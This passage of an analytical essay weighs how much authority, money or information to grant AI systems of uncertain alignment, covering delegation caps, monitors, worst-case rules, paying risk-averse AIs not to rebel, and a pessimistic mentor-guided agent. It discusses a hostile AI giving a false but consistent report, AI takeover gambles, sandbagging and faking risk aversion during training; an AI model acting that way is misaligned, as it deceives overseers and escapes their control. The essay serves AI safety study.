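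However, better alignment and less uncertainty about the AI's bias are complements in reducing the firm's loss. Improving either makes improving the other more valuable, at least when the possible biases are spread symmetrically around the mean. A better-aligned AI gets a looser cap and therefore more discretion, so reducing uncertainty about its bias helps the firm more. Without a cap, the value of improving one would not depend on the other.

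Lower variance reduces the loss only if the best cap is more than twice the mean bias. It can increase the loss when the mean bias is high, because the cap then already blocks much of the damage from an AI that is worse than average, while the firm still gains if the AI is better than average.

This result depends on what the firm is comparing. Lowering the variance in the model means replacing an AI whose bias might be 0.3 or 0.5 with a different AI whose bias is certainly 0.4. Interpretability research on an existing system would instead tell the firm whether its bias is 0.3 or 0.5. This can't make the firm worse off, because it could always keep the old cap. The table compares the two when the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below the mean:

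| Mean bias | Loss avoided by switching to an AI with exactly the mean bias | Loss avoided by learning the current AI's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0068 | 0.0008 |
| 0.3 | 0.0009 | 0.0029 |
| 0.4 | −0.0021 | 0.0039 |

Learning the AI's bias is more valuable when the mean bias is higher, so alignment and interpretability are substitutes in this sense. The paper therefore doesn't imply that studying a badly aligned system is a waste of effort.

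The result is more useful for choosing between training methods. In one of the paper's illustrations, the first method leaves a mean bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The second is better aligned on average but more uncertain, with a mean bias of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Without a cap, the first method has the lower loss (0.106 against 0.116). With the best cap for each, the second has a slightly lower loss (0.054 against 0.056), because the cap limits the harm from the highest biases.

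### Letting a second AI set the cap

A firm that can't see the AI's bias might use a second AI that can, perhaps by reading the first one's reasoning. Bergemann and colleagues consider a monitor that learns the bias and then chooses the permitted range, but may have a bias of its own. When the AI's bias is either 0.1 or 0.4, setting one common cap gives a loss of 0.047. An unbiased monitor would reduce the loss to 0.042, and a monitor with a bias of 0.05 would reduce it to 0.044. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 would raise it to 0.049, so in that case the firm should set the cap itself.

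The monitor is more useful if it can set the AI's rewards, because it can then make the AI rent exactly what the monitor would like. The firm loses only the square of the monitor's bias, or 0.01 if that bias is 0.1. Bergemann and colleagues also design a set of reward schemes from which even a biased monitor would choose the one that makes the AI rent θ. The monitor has a reason not to misreport the AI's bias, because the scheme it would then pick sometimes leads the AI to take a wildly wrong action. This design seems fragile, because an honest mistake by the monitor would have the same effect.

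### Steeper losses and disasters

With a squared loss, doubling an error quadruples the loss. Many AI failures may get worse faster than that, but a steeper loss doesn't always require a tighter cap. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) studies the same problem with other loss functions in which equal errors in either direction produce equal losses. If the principal knows the bias, the best cap is still 1 − b however steep the loss, because the cap has to balance two equally long ranges.

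A steeper loss tightens the cap when the bias is uncertain, because the firm cares more about the large overshoots of the most biased AI it might have. If the loss is the nth power of the error, the best cap is 1 − (average of bⁿ)^(1/n). For an AI whose bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, this is 0.71 for a squared loss and 0.66 for a fourth power. As n grows, the cap approaches 0.6, the best cap for an AI known to have a bias of 0.4.

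Tanner also shows that one common cap is still best for every power of 2 or more. Below 2, the principal does better by letting the agent choose between two ranges, provided all the possible biases are less than one half. One range has a gap in the middle, while the other has no gap but a higher minimum and a lower maximum. A less biased agent picks the range with the gap because it values being able to take low actions. A more biased agent rarely wants to take low actions, so it picks the range without a gap and is held to the lower maximum. The gap makes the less biased agent's actions more erratic, which a sufficiently risk-averse principal won't accept.

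The cap also gets tighter if renting too much is worse than renting too little. With b = 0.25, the best cap falls from 0.75 to 0.5 if overshooting is four times as bad as undershooting by the same amount. If it is nine times as bad, the cap falls to 0.25. The AI would then always rent 0.25, and the firm could rent that amount without the AI.

In their two cap examples, which they call deliberately stylised, Bergemann and colleagues assume the AI never wants to do too little. If it might, the firm also needs to set a minimum. Many kinds of misalignment aren't about the size of an action, such as when an AI stays within its spending limit but buys the wrong thing.

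The examples also leave out catastrophes. Suppose any order above 0.7 has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 10. With a bias of 0.25 and a cap of 0.75, the AI would place such an order 55% of the time. This would add 0.055 to the expected loss, more than doubling it. Lowering the cap to 0.7 would remove the risk and add only 0.0007 to the ordinary loss, because that loss changes very little near the best cap. A firm that suspects a danger just below its cap should therefore lower the cap, but it needs some idea of where the danger starts.

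## Choosing for the worst case

To set the caps in the last section, a firm needs probabilities for the biases its AI might have. Without them, a principal can still work out the best and worst outcomes each grant could lead to. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) does this for a grant of information. The principal is a designer who decides which patients get a risky treatment and what to show an AI about the patients. The AI may be trying to help or to do harm.

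### A false report that fits the data

Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment, but the designer doesn't know which ones. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0, because treating everybody would give 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient.

The designer then shows the AI an attribute, say a pattern in the heartbeat, that 40% of patients have and 60% lack. The designer knows nothing about how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports what share of each group needs treatment, and the designer treats a group if its reported share is at least half. The designer can check only that the two shares are consistent with the known share of all patients who need treatment, which is also 40%.

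In the best case, the patients with the pattern are exactly the ones who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The designer treats them and gets 0.4. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody with the pattern does and that two thirds of the other patients do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report passes the check. The designer treats the other 60%, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

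If w is the weight on the worst case, the grant is worth

(1 − w) × 0.4 − w × 0.6 = 0.4 − w

so it beats using no AI only if w is below 0.4. This is the Hurwicz rule with an optimism of 1 − w. Fudenberg and Liang point out that w could also be the probability that the AI is misaligned, which would make the designer an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

### Restricting the AI to rare groups

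The designer can also show the AI an attribute that singles out fewer patients. To get a group treated, the AI has to claim that at least half of it needs treatment. Only 40% of all patients do, so the group can't contain more than 80% of all patients. If the attribute separates slightly under 20% of patients from the rest, the larger group exceeds that limit, and the AI can influence only the treatment of the smaller one.

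| What the AI sees | Worst case | Best case | Value at weight w | Best choice if w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ("distrust point") | 0 | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| An attribute of just under 20% of patients ("hedge point") | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4w | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| An attribute of 40% of patients ("trust point") | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 − w | below 1/3 |

The designer should therefore cut back before the full grant becomes worse than no AI. At w = 0.35, for example, the full grant is still worth 0.05, but the hedge is worth 0.06.

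These three points are the corners of what Fudenberg and Liang call the efficient frontier, the set of choices for which no other choice does better in one case without doing worse in the other. Between the distrust point and the hedge point, each unit gained in the best case lowers the worst case by one unit. Between the hedge point and the trust point, each unit gained lowers the worst case by two, because a hostile AI can now get the larger group treated instead.

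If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, a hostile AI can't do this with any attribute the designer would want to use, and the hedge point disappears. Suppose 30% need treatment. An attribute that singles out a share q of patients, up to 30%, then gives q in the best case and −q in the worst. A designer who weighs the two cases shows the AI the 30% attribute if w is below one half and nothing if it is above. But a designer who insists on never mistreating more than 10% of patients can choose an attribute that singles out 10%, or several rarer ones that add up to 10%. This limits the harm even if the designer knows nothing about the AI's aims.

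Designers usually know something about different kinds of patient. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital groups patients by age and frequency of irregular heartbeats. In two of the groups, 65% and 52% of patients need treatment, and in every other group the share is below one third or above two thirds. When w is low, the hospital gives the AI full information about everyone. By the paper's formulas, the hospital first restricts the AI at w = 12.5%, limiting its influence in the 65% group to 30% of patients. At a w of about 48%, it limits the AI's influence in the 52% group to 4% of patients, and at w = 50% it stops using the AI.

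The hospital starts with the 65% group because the restriction lowers that group's best case only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.60, and raises its worst case from −0.35 to 0. In the 52% group, the best case falls from 0.52 to 0.08, because an AI that can influence only 4% of patients can provide little benefit.

So far the best case has required both a helpful AI and a useful attribute. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Liang separate the two for populations in which fewer than a third need treatment. If the attribute is useless, even a helpful AI can't improve on 0. If the attribute is as useful as possible, the worst a hostile AI can do is hide it, which also gives 0. Let b be the weight on the attribute being useless. Sharing the attribute with the AI is then worthwhile only if w + b is less than 1. A designer who is fairly sure that the attribute is useless, with b = 0.8, should share it only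 if w is below 0.2.

The designer may also know some limits on what the attribute can show. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute can show that someone definitely needs it but never that someone definitely doesn't. A hostile AI then can't pick out a group in which nobody benefits. At w = 0.5, the best such attribute singles out about 16% of patients and leaves everyone with at least a 16% chance of needing treatment. The best case is 0.16 and the worst is −0.11, so the AI is worth using, and it stays worth using until w reaches about 0.71. However, the designer has to know these limits beforehand, which is a strong assumption when they don't otherwise know what the attribute means.

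In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI is either perfectly aligned or seeks the worst possible result. They leave partial alignment to future work. This worst case may be too pessimistic for a system with ordinary flaws, because a misaligned AI can be much less harmful than a malicious one, as Marklund and colleagues illustrate with their spider-phobic city builder. The worst case is also too optimistic in one way, because the AI only gives advice about a single decision and so can do nothing worse than get the wrong patients treated.

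### When the worst case should decide

The designer's choice depends heavily on the weight w, and a designer without probabilities has no obvious way to set it. If all the weight is on the worst case, the rule becomes maximin and the AI never receives any information.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known defence of a milder rule, Γ-maximin, which judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. They used two weaker conditions in place of von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing a third gamble into both options. One is that mixing the same sure outcome into both options never reverses their ranking. The other is that someone indifferent between two options never minds letting a coin decide between them, and may prefer it.

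In Ellsberg's urn, two thirds of the balls are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, so a bet on either colour has an unknown chance of winning. But if you flip a coin to choose the colour, your chance of winning is exactly one third whatever the proportion. Because the coin removes the ambiguity, a cautious person can reasonably prefer it to either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets these conditions and some standard ones chooses as if applying their rule to some set of probabilities.

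The theorem doesn't determine how wide the set of probabilities should be. Suppose the designer thinks the chance of the worst case in the 40% example is between 10% and 45%. At 45%, the full grant is worth −0.05, the hedge 0.02 and no AI 0, so the designer hedges. If the top of the range were 30%, the designer would give the full grant. If the range includes every probability, the rule becomes maximin, which ignores how likely the worst case is.

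The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know what place they would have in society would choose its principles of justice by maximin, the rule of picking the option with the best worst case. The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the rule leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or a good one in Chicago, but getting to Chicago means taking a plane that might crash. Maximin recommends the bad job, whether the chance of a crash is one in two or one in a billion.

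The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example that doesn't involve a crash, comparing an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. If the better outcome has a 99% chance in each case, this choice gives up almost 8 units on average to avoid a 1% chance of ending up one unit lower.

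Rawls didn't recommend maximin for cases like these. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets out his conditions in *‘We simply do not know’*, part of the article *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Rawls called the rule a maxim for special circumstances, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner later turned those circumstances into a precautionary principle. According to Gardiner, a principal should avoid the worst case when:

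- it has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- it cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with two options. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the probabilities, the second looks clearly better. But Sunstein notes that the first might well be better if it had a 99.99999% chance of paying the $100.

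Gardiner thought his principle matched people's intuitions about climate change and genetically modified crops. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this. Sunstein says the crops example now looks badly out of date, which should worry anyone who wants to apply the principle to a new technology.

A decision about whether to use AI at all will often fail the second condition. In the treatment example, a designer who shows the AI nothing gives up the chance to treat 40% of the patients correctly. Sunstein similarly argues that a regulator who eliminated the worst cases of AI in general would also give up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

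Gardiner's conditions fit better when the principal is deciding on a single permission. Suppose the firm's AI writes software almost equally well whether or not it can delete the backups. Withholding that permission loses the firm almost nothing and removes an unacceptable outcome, so the firm doesn't need to know how likely the AI is to delete them. A firm that hands out hundreds of permissions may not notice which ones bring almost no benefit, so choosing for the worst case could prevent a disaster. That is true even if the rule is trivial, as some critics would say, because anybody would pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe.

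The second condition has another reading, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Aldred. Some outcomes may be so bad that no gain from AI, however large, could make up for them. This reading makes the principle apply much more widely, but it also brings back Harsanyi's objection, because even a minute chance of such an outcome would then determine the choice.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general but accepts it in four kinds of case: when the worst case is very bad and fairly likely; when it is unlikely but so bad that removing it has the higher expected value; when the probabilities are unknown; and when the distribution has fat tails, which make extreme outcomes more likely than usual. When the probabilities are known, weighing costs against benefits would usually lead to the same decision, so maximin matters mainly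 when they are unknown.

Even then the principal may be able to do without it. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, Sunstein would adopt it without asking for probabilities. He would likewise reject a ban on a use of AI whose costs are $500 million and whose benefits are at least $600 million. A range can also be enough when the unknown is a probability. The designer in the 40% example doesn't need the exact value of w, only whether it is below one third, between one third and one half, or above one half. This method doesn't help when both costs and benefits could be anywhere from zero to enormous.

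In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a different kind of rule, in which a principal rejects every option with any chance of an outcome below a fixed floor and then chooses among the rest by other means. With a floor of −50, the firm in the first example would reject the full grant, which could lose 100, and choose the limited one, which has the higher expected value of the two remaining options. Under maximin it granted nothing, just to avoid a loss of 5. Fudenberg and Liang's designer who won't mistreat more than 10% of patients follows a rule of this kind. Almost any real grant has some tiny chance of a terrible outcome, so the firm would have to ignore chances below a certain size.

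Precise versions of the precautionary principle can also conflict with basic norms. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) extends earlier proofs of this by Peterson. Suppose two AI systems each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first has a 60% chance of a large gain and a 30% chance of a small one, and the second has these two chances reversed. One version of the principle compares options by their chance of catastrophe and, if the chances are equal, rules out neither. It therefore permits choosing the second system, even though the first is obviously better.

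Stewart's proof doesn't assume that the principal can compare every pair of probabilities or every pair of outcomes, so defenders of precaution can't rebut it by appealing to deep uncertainty. The easiest way to avoid its conclusion is to let other merits break ties, and Stewart accepts that defenders may want to do this. He also extends a second of Peterson's proofs, which covers a version of the principle with no rule about ties.

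### When refusing is also dangerous

The discussion so far has treated refusal as the safe option. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* objects that precaution often forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Stewart gives slowing down AI research as an example of how hard the consequences are to judge, since it might help prevent human extinction or delay major improvements in the lives of millions.

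Fudenberg and Liang's payoffs also make using no AI look safe, because an untreated patient counts as 0 even if the patient needed treatment. If each untreated patient who needed treatment counted as −0.5 instead, using no AI in the 40% example would lose 0.2 whether the designer treated nobody or everybody. The worst case of the full grant would fall to −0.8, because it would now include the harm to patients who needed treatment and didn't get it. Even so, the full grant would beat no AI up to w = 0.5, compared with 0.4 before.

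People can also disagree about which option is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
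|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

A principal who follows maximin does nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding the iron is −17. A principal who follows minimax regret adds the iron, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considers maximin the properly cautious rule because precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits the principal might miss out on. The same choice arises with a powerful AI that might solve a serious problem or make it worse.

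The usual reply is that the two dangers may not be equally credible. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of precaution seem to agree that it makes sense only against realistic threats. Daniel Steel adds that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. To find a version that meets this test, the principal first decides what counts as harm, then sets the lowest standard of evidence that avoids contradictory recommendations.

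Suppose a hospital deciding whether to use an AI system avoids anything that could conceivably kill many patients. This rules out both using the AI and refusing it, since either could. The hospital could instead count only dangers backed by some evidence, such as records or test results. If its records show that patients die because doctors miss their condition, and the case against the AI is purely theoretical, this rule favours using the AI. If the AI has given false reports in tests and patients do well without it, the rule favours refusing. Comparing how plausible the dangers are therefore doesn't always support the more restrictive choice.

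The principal can also compare how easily it could undo each result. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments singled out "serious or irreversible damage". A hospital that refuses an AI this year can accept it next year, but it can't reverse a harmful operation. This is a good reason to refuse if little is lost by waiting, but a poor one if patients die in the meantime, because their deaths are irreversible too.

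The reply is sensible, but it gives up much of what made worst-case rules attractive. The ethicist David Resnik argues that plausibility differs from probability, since a threat can have a coherent scientific argument behind it and still be nearly impossible. The principal can use plausibility in this sense to remove fantasies from the list, but to choose between two threats that both have good arguments behind them, the principal needs at least a rough idea of which is more likely.

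### False assurance and missed benefits

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues for caution in choosing schemes to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, with human interests. Researchers can mistakenly reject a scheme that would have worked, which delays the benefits, or trust one that then fails, which may cause an existential catastrophe. Worley expects nearly all outcomes to be either very good or catastrophic, and concludes that, all else equal, researchers should prefer the first mistake.

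Many writers on precaution think a regulator should worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. In ordinary science, by contrast, researchers try hardest to avoid claiming an effect that doesn't exist. Worley gives the same advice as the writers on precaution but uses "false positive" to mean false assurance, whereas they use it to mean a false alarm about a harmless substance.

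The argument doesn't need maximin. Let F be the loss from trusting a scheme that fails, M the benefit from trusting one that works, and q the chance that the scheme fails. Trusting it has a positive expected value if

q < M/(M + F)

If failure is 999 times as bad as success is good, the chance of failure has to be below 0.1%. A scheme with good enough evidence behind it could meet this demanding standard, which loosens as the possible benefits grow.

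The words "all else equal" matter because a stricter test can also reject more good schemes. Suppose it cuts the share of bad schemes that pass from 2% to 1% but raises the share of good schemes that fail from 10% to 60%. If half of all schemes are good, the stricter test is worthwhile only if F, the loss from accepting a bad scheme, is more than 50 times M, the loss from rejecting a good one. If 90% are good, F has to be more than 450 times M. Worley thinks the loss from failure would be astronomically large, which would make the stricter test clearly worthwhile, but it probably isn't worthwhile for a firm whose AI might break a website.

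The premise that outcomes cluster at two extremes also fits some decisions better than others. The firm with the limited grant can lose 5, find out that something is wrong and switch the system off. When failures are small and visible, a firm can learn from trusting a few bad systems without losing much.

Rejecting a good scheme may also do more than cause a delay. Worley assumes that somebody will build AGI eventually. Suppose that if a careful developer holds back, there is a 5% chance that a careless one goes first and causes the same catastrophe, which the careful developer could have prevented by going ahead. Leaving the benefits aside, the careful developer should then go ahead if its own scheme has less than a 5% chance of failing. This threshold is 50 times the 0.1% above. However, every developer may believe that it is the careful one.

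Worley also applies the argument to philosophical assumptions, which nobody can test. If designers wrongly assume that there are moral facts, their AGI might adopt a false principle and override what people want. In Worley's example, Alice wants to be the only one who eats cake. An AGI that takes the Golden Rule as a moral fact reasons that since she doesn't want others to have cake, she can't want it herself. Worley therefore recommends an AGI that stays open about whether moral facts exist. This seems reasonable because it sacrifices little, but the method has the weakness Harsanyi saw in maximin. It selects assumptions by the harm they would do if false and ignores how likely they are to be true.

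A preference for false alarms can distort what people believe. Some defenders of precaution would give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety, and critics reply that years of this would leave regulators with a badly skewed picture of the world. The formula above avoids the problem by putting the asymmetry in F and M. A safety team can then report its honest estimate of q and leave the caution to whoever decides.

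The burden of proof can also affect whether developers investigate risks. A developer that must show, to some reasonable standard, that its system is safe has a reason to investigate, but it may do better not to if the system is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise.

Toxicologists allow for what they don't know by taking the exposure that proved acceptable in animal experiments and usually dividing it by 100 to get an acceptable dose for people. A firm could do something similar with money, for instance by letting an AI spend a hundredth of the amount it handled properly in tests. If the AI behaved well only because it recognised the tests, this margin would still limit the size of a loss, but it would no longer make a loss unlikely.

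## How the AI's own attitude to risk changes what it can be given

How much an AI system can be given depends on its own attitude to risk as well as the principal's. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and compute. If such a system turned out to be misaligned, it would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on taking control, so people could pay it to cooperate.

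### What cooperation would cost

Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing all resources, and that it gets nothing if it fails. If its utility is proportional to its resources, it is indifferent between this gamble and a guaranteed half. If its utility is the square root of its resources, a guaranteed quarter is enough, because √0.25 is half of √1. But the AI may doubt that people will keep a promise to give it a share. If it thinks they are only 51% likely to do so, the linear AI needs to be promised 98% of all resources and the square-root AI 96%.

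Thornley and MacAskill therefore want utility to level off much sooner. They recommend the exponential function from the first section, 1 − e^(−αw), where w is now the AI's wealth in dollars and α is its coefficient of risk aversion. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). The function never rises above 1, however large the prize, which was a drawback for the firm but is the reason to use it here. With α = 0.01, $1,000 has a utility of 0.99995 for the AI, and the entire universe has a utility of 1.

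Let p be the chance the AI gives its rebellion, and s the chance it gives to being paid if it cooperates. It cooperates if s × u(offer) is greater than p, so the offer has to be larger than

−(1/α) × ln(1 − p/s)

| The AI's utility | Offer needed if payment is certain | Offer needed if payment is 51% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% of everything | 98% of everything |
| Square root | 25% of everything | 96% of everything |
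| Exponential, α = 0.000001 | about $700,000 | about $3.9 million |
| Exponential, α = 0.01 | about $70 | about $390 |

All these rows are based on a 50% chance of successful rebellion. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, the last figure is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill would pay many times more, partly as a margin for error and partly because the AI might have interests that matter morally.

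This kind of risk aversion could make it safe to grant an AI much more. Suppose control of everything is worth a quadrillion dollars, and the AI thinks a promised $1,000 is 90% likely to arrive (s = 0.9). The promise deters a linear AI from rebelling only if the rebellion's chance of success is below about one in a trillion, so the principal can't safely give it anything that might help it rebel. An AI with α = 0.01 is deterred up to a chance of almost 90%. The principal can also safely grant more if it keeps its promises, because a good record raises s.

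No payment works once the AI is surer of winning than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful systems may reach that point. They hope to prepare for it by paying earlier systems to reveal their misalignment and do safety research.

Too much risk aversion also limits what an AI can safely be given, because the AI may prefer a small, near-certain theft to a larger but uncertain reward for cooperating. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01 it cooperates, but if α is above about 0.07 it steals. A principal could more safely give such an AI access to a weapons laboratory than to small sums of money that are easy to steal.

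Outsiders could also pay the AI. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI will usually trust its developer more than a stranger, whose offer might be a test, and that a bigger offer can't make up for less trust. But the same reasoning works against a developer that has broken its promises. If the AI thinks it has a 51% chance of receiving the developer's $394 and a 60% chance of receiving an outsider's money, the outsider can hire it for $200.

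A principal could pay a risk-averse AI in a way that encourages it to take bigger risks with the principal's money, as hedge funds do with bonuses for traders who are cautious about their own wealth. Payment might also stop a misaligned AI from sandbagging. If finishing a safety task would cut its chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, an AI with utility linear in resources would require almost 2% of the universe as payment, while a risk-averse AI with α = 0.01 would require about $2. The principal still has to tell good work from bad, which is hard in safety research. Thornley and MacAskill suggest auditing the work or delaying payment until somebody can judge it.

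### Whether training can produce such an AI

Leading models are far less risk-averse than this. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum and a coin flip that paid either 50% more or 50% less than its average. They worked out how much of the average each model would give up for certainty. As the average rose from $10 to $10 million, the share rose from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. An AI with square-root utility would give up about 7% at any stakes. At $10 million, the AI that Thornley and MacAskill describe would give up almost 50%, and even one with α = 0.000001 would give up 43%.

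Models have mostly become more risk-neutral over time. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models more often just calculate the expected value and follow it. In one of their scenarios, an AI chooses how many of every 100 decisions it may make without human review. It can take a fixed number or a coin flip between 80 and 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a sure 34 because the coin flip averages 45. Claude Opus 5 took a sure 14, explaining that it shouldn't be trying to maximise its own autonomy. These were hypothetical questions, and a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice. Still, a principal would want to know about such differences before giving a system more autonomy.

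In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to train the exponential attitude into four open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote twelve versions of a "constitution", a short description of a risk-averse character. They then used a copy of each model that could see the constitution to train a copy that couldn't. One test question gives the AI $70,000 and a choice between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of winning $28,000, the second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000, and losing either one means losing the whole $70,000. An AI with α = 0.01 should choose the first.

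The two Gemma models learned to choose almost as their teachers did, while the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for instance by hiding the choice inside a longer piece of work, the best Qwen students made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the standard questions did so 46% to 57% of the time. This comparison overstates the method's advantage because it uses the best of twelve students, and direct training worked as well or better on Gemma. The larger Gemma student was also too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also developed a stronger preference for quick rewards, which was unintended.

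The main objection is that an AI can learn to be careful with thousands of dollars and still gamble when it has a real chance of taking over, and nobody can safely train it on that choice. Thornley and MacAskill reply that every alignment method has this problem, and that developers can at least train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes up to $100,000. In their first experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical stakes. They also point out that the AI needs only a rough preference for a likely payment over a less likely takeover, whatever else it values. Nobody has yet tested whether risk aversion carries over from hypothetical prizes to real power, and I would give that gap more weight than the encouraging results so far.

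A second objection is that an ambitious AI could fake risk aversion during training. Thornley and MacAskill concede that this would be a serious problem, but they hope risk aversion is simple enough for a system to learn before it can scheme. In earlier work, GPT-4o learned it from only 32 examples, although that doesn't show that it would persist in a system with strong aims of its own.

Some critics would prefer early misaligned systems to be bold, because a failed rebellion would be a much clearer warning than an accepted deal. But an AI bold enough to rebel might succeed. Critics also worry that a risk-averse AI would wait until its chances were better. If so, the proposal depends on what people achieve with the AI's help in the meantime.

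### An agent that plans for the worst

Thornley and MacAskill's AI is averse to risk even when it knows the probabilities. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that is cautious about its own ignorance. The agent starts with many models of how the world might work and updates their probabilities as it learns. It keeps the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold β. It then chooses a plan by Γ-maximin, using these models as the set of probabilities.

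Such an agent would never explore, because anything new looks bad under some model. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, who could be a careful human. The agent hands over control when the mentor's way of acting looks sufficiently better than its own best plan, and it learns from what happens.

Suppose the firm's AI could save storage costs by deleting the backups, which nobody has ever done. The AI assigns 98% probability to a model in which this is harmless and 2% to one in which it ends all future reward. Both models fit everything that has happened so far equally well, so no evidence can separate them. If β is 95%, the AI keeps only the first model and deletes the backups, but if β is 99%, it keeps both models and leaves the backups alone.

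The safety guarantee is roughly that if the agent's models include enough of these warnings and β is high enough, the agent won't be the one to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The designer doesn't have to list the dangerous events. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help.

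The drawback is that the agent treats useful novelties the same way. A new compression format might halve the storage bill, but the agent could refuse to use it until the mentor had tried it. A higher β gives more protection but rules out more good plans. The agent can still outperform its mentor by combining familiar steps better, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Like a quantilizer, it relies on a trusted person's behaviour, and a careless mentor can set dangerous precedents. The agent is also idealised, because no real computer could work through all the models it considers.

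### Whose attitude the AI should carry

An aligned AI needs some attitude to risk too. In 2024, Clatterbuck and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities distinguished two ways to choose one. If the AI is a proxy for its user, it should take the risks that the user would take, within limits that protect other people. If it is more like an off-the-shelf tool, the developer should set a sensible attitude and let users decide whether to buy the tool. Clatterbuck and colleagues also doubted that a system should learn someone's attitude to risk from choices between invented lotteries, and preferred using real behaviour and people's general descriptions of themselves.

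Some current models choose more cautiously for a person than for themselves. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, a coin flip paid 20 tokens or nothing. Claude Opus 5 would swap the flip for about 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and about 8.0 when choosing for a person. For Kimi K3, the amounts were 9.6 and 7.8. Four of the nine models made no meaningful distinction between the two cases, so a cautious user might get an agent that takes more risk than she would.

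The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that it isn't obvious whose attitude to risk the AI should match, which she calls the moral proxy problem. In an example similar to hers, a rescue service's AI can send a team to one accident, where it is certain to save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but someone who faces this choice once could reasonably prefer the first.

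The developer faces many such choices. Over 100 of them, the cautious policy saves 100 people. If the gambles are independent, the bold policy saves 150 on average and has a better than 99.9% chance of saving more than 100. Caution that is reasonable in each case therefore saves about 50 fewer people in total. An AI that acts for the local rescue team should perhaps be cautious, while one that acts for the developer or the regulator should be close to risk-neutral.

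But copies of one AI can fail together. Suppose a flaw in their shared software has a 10% chance of making every bold rescue fail, and each rescue otherwise has a five in nine chance of success. Each rescue still has a 50% chance of success overall, and the average is still 150. But the bold policy now has at least a 10% chance of saving nobody, however many rescues there are. This gives the developer a reason for caution that the single user doesn't see.

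Exponential risk aversion doesn't weaken when independent gambles are repeated. An AI with α = 0.01 values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, and 100 independent flips at about $3,800. It would rather have a sure $4,000, even though the flips have a 97% chance of paying more. Thornley and MacAskill count this as an advantage, because the AI can't reason its way into taking more risk by thinking about its many copies. The attitude would be costly for a firm that used the AI to make thousands of small decisions.

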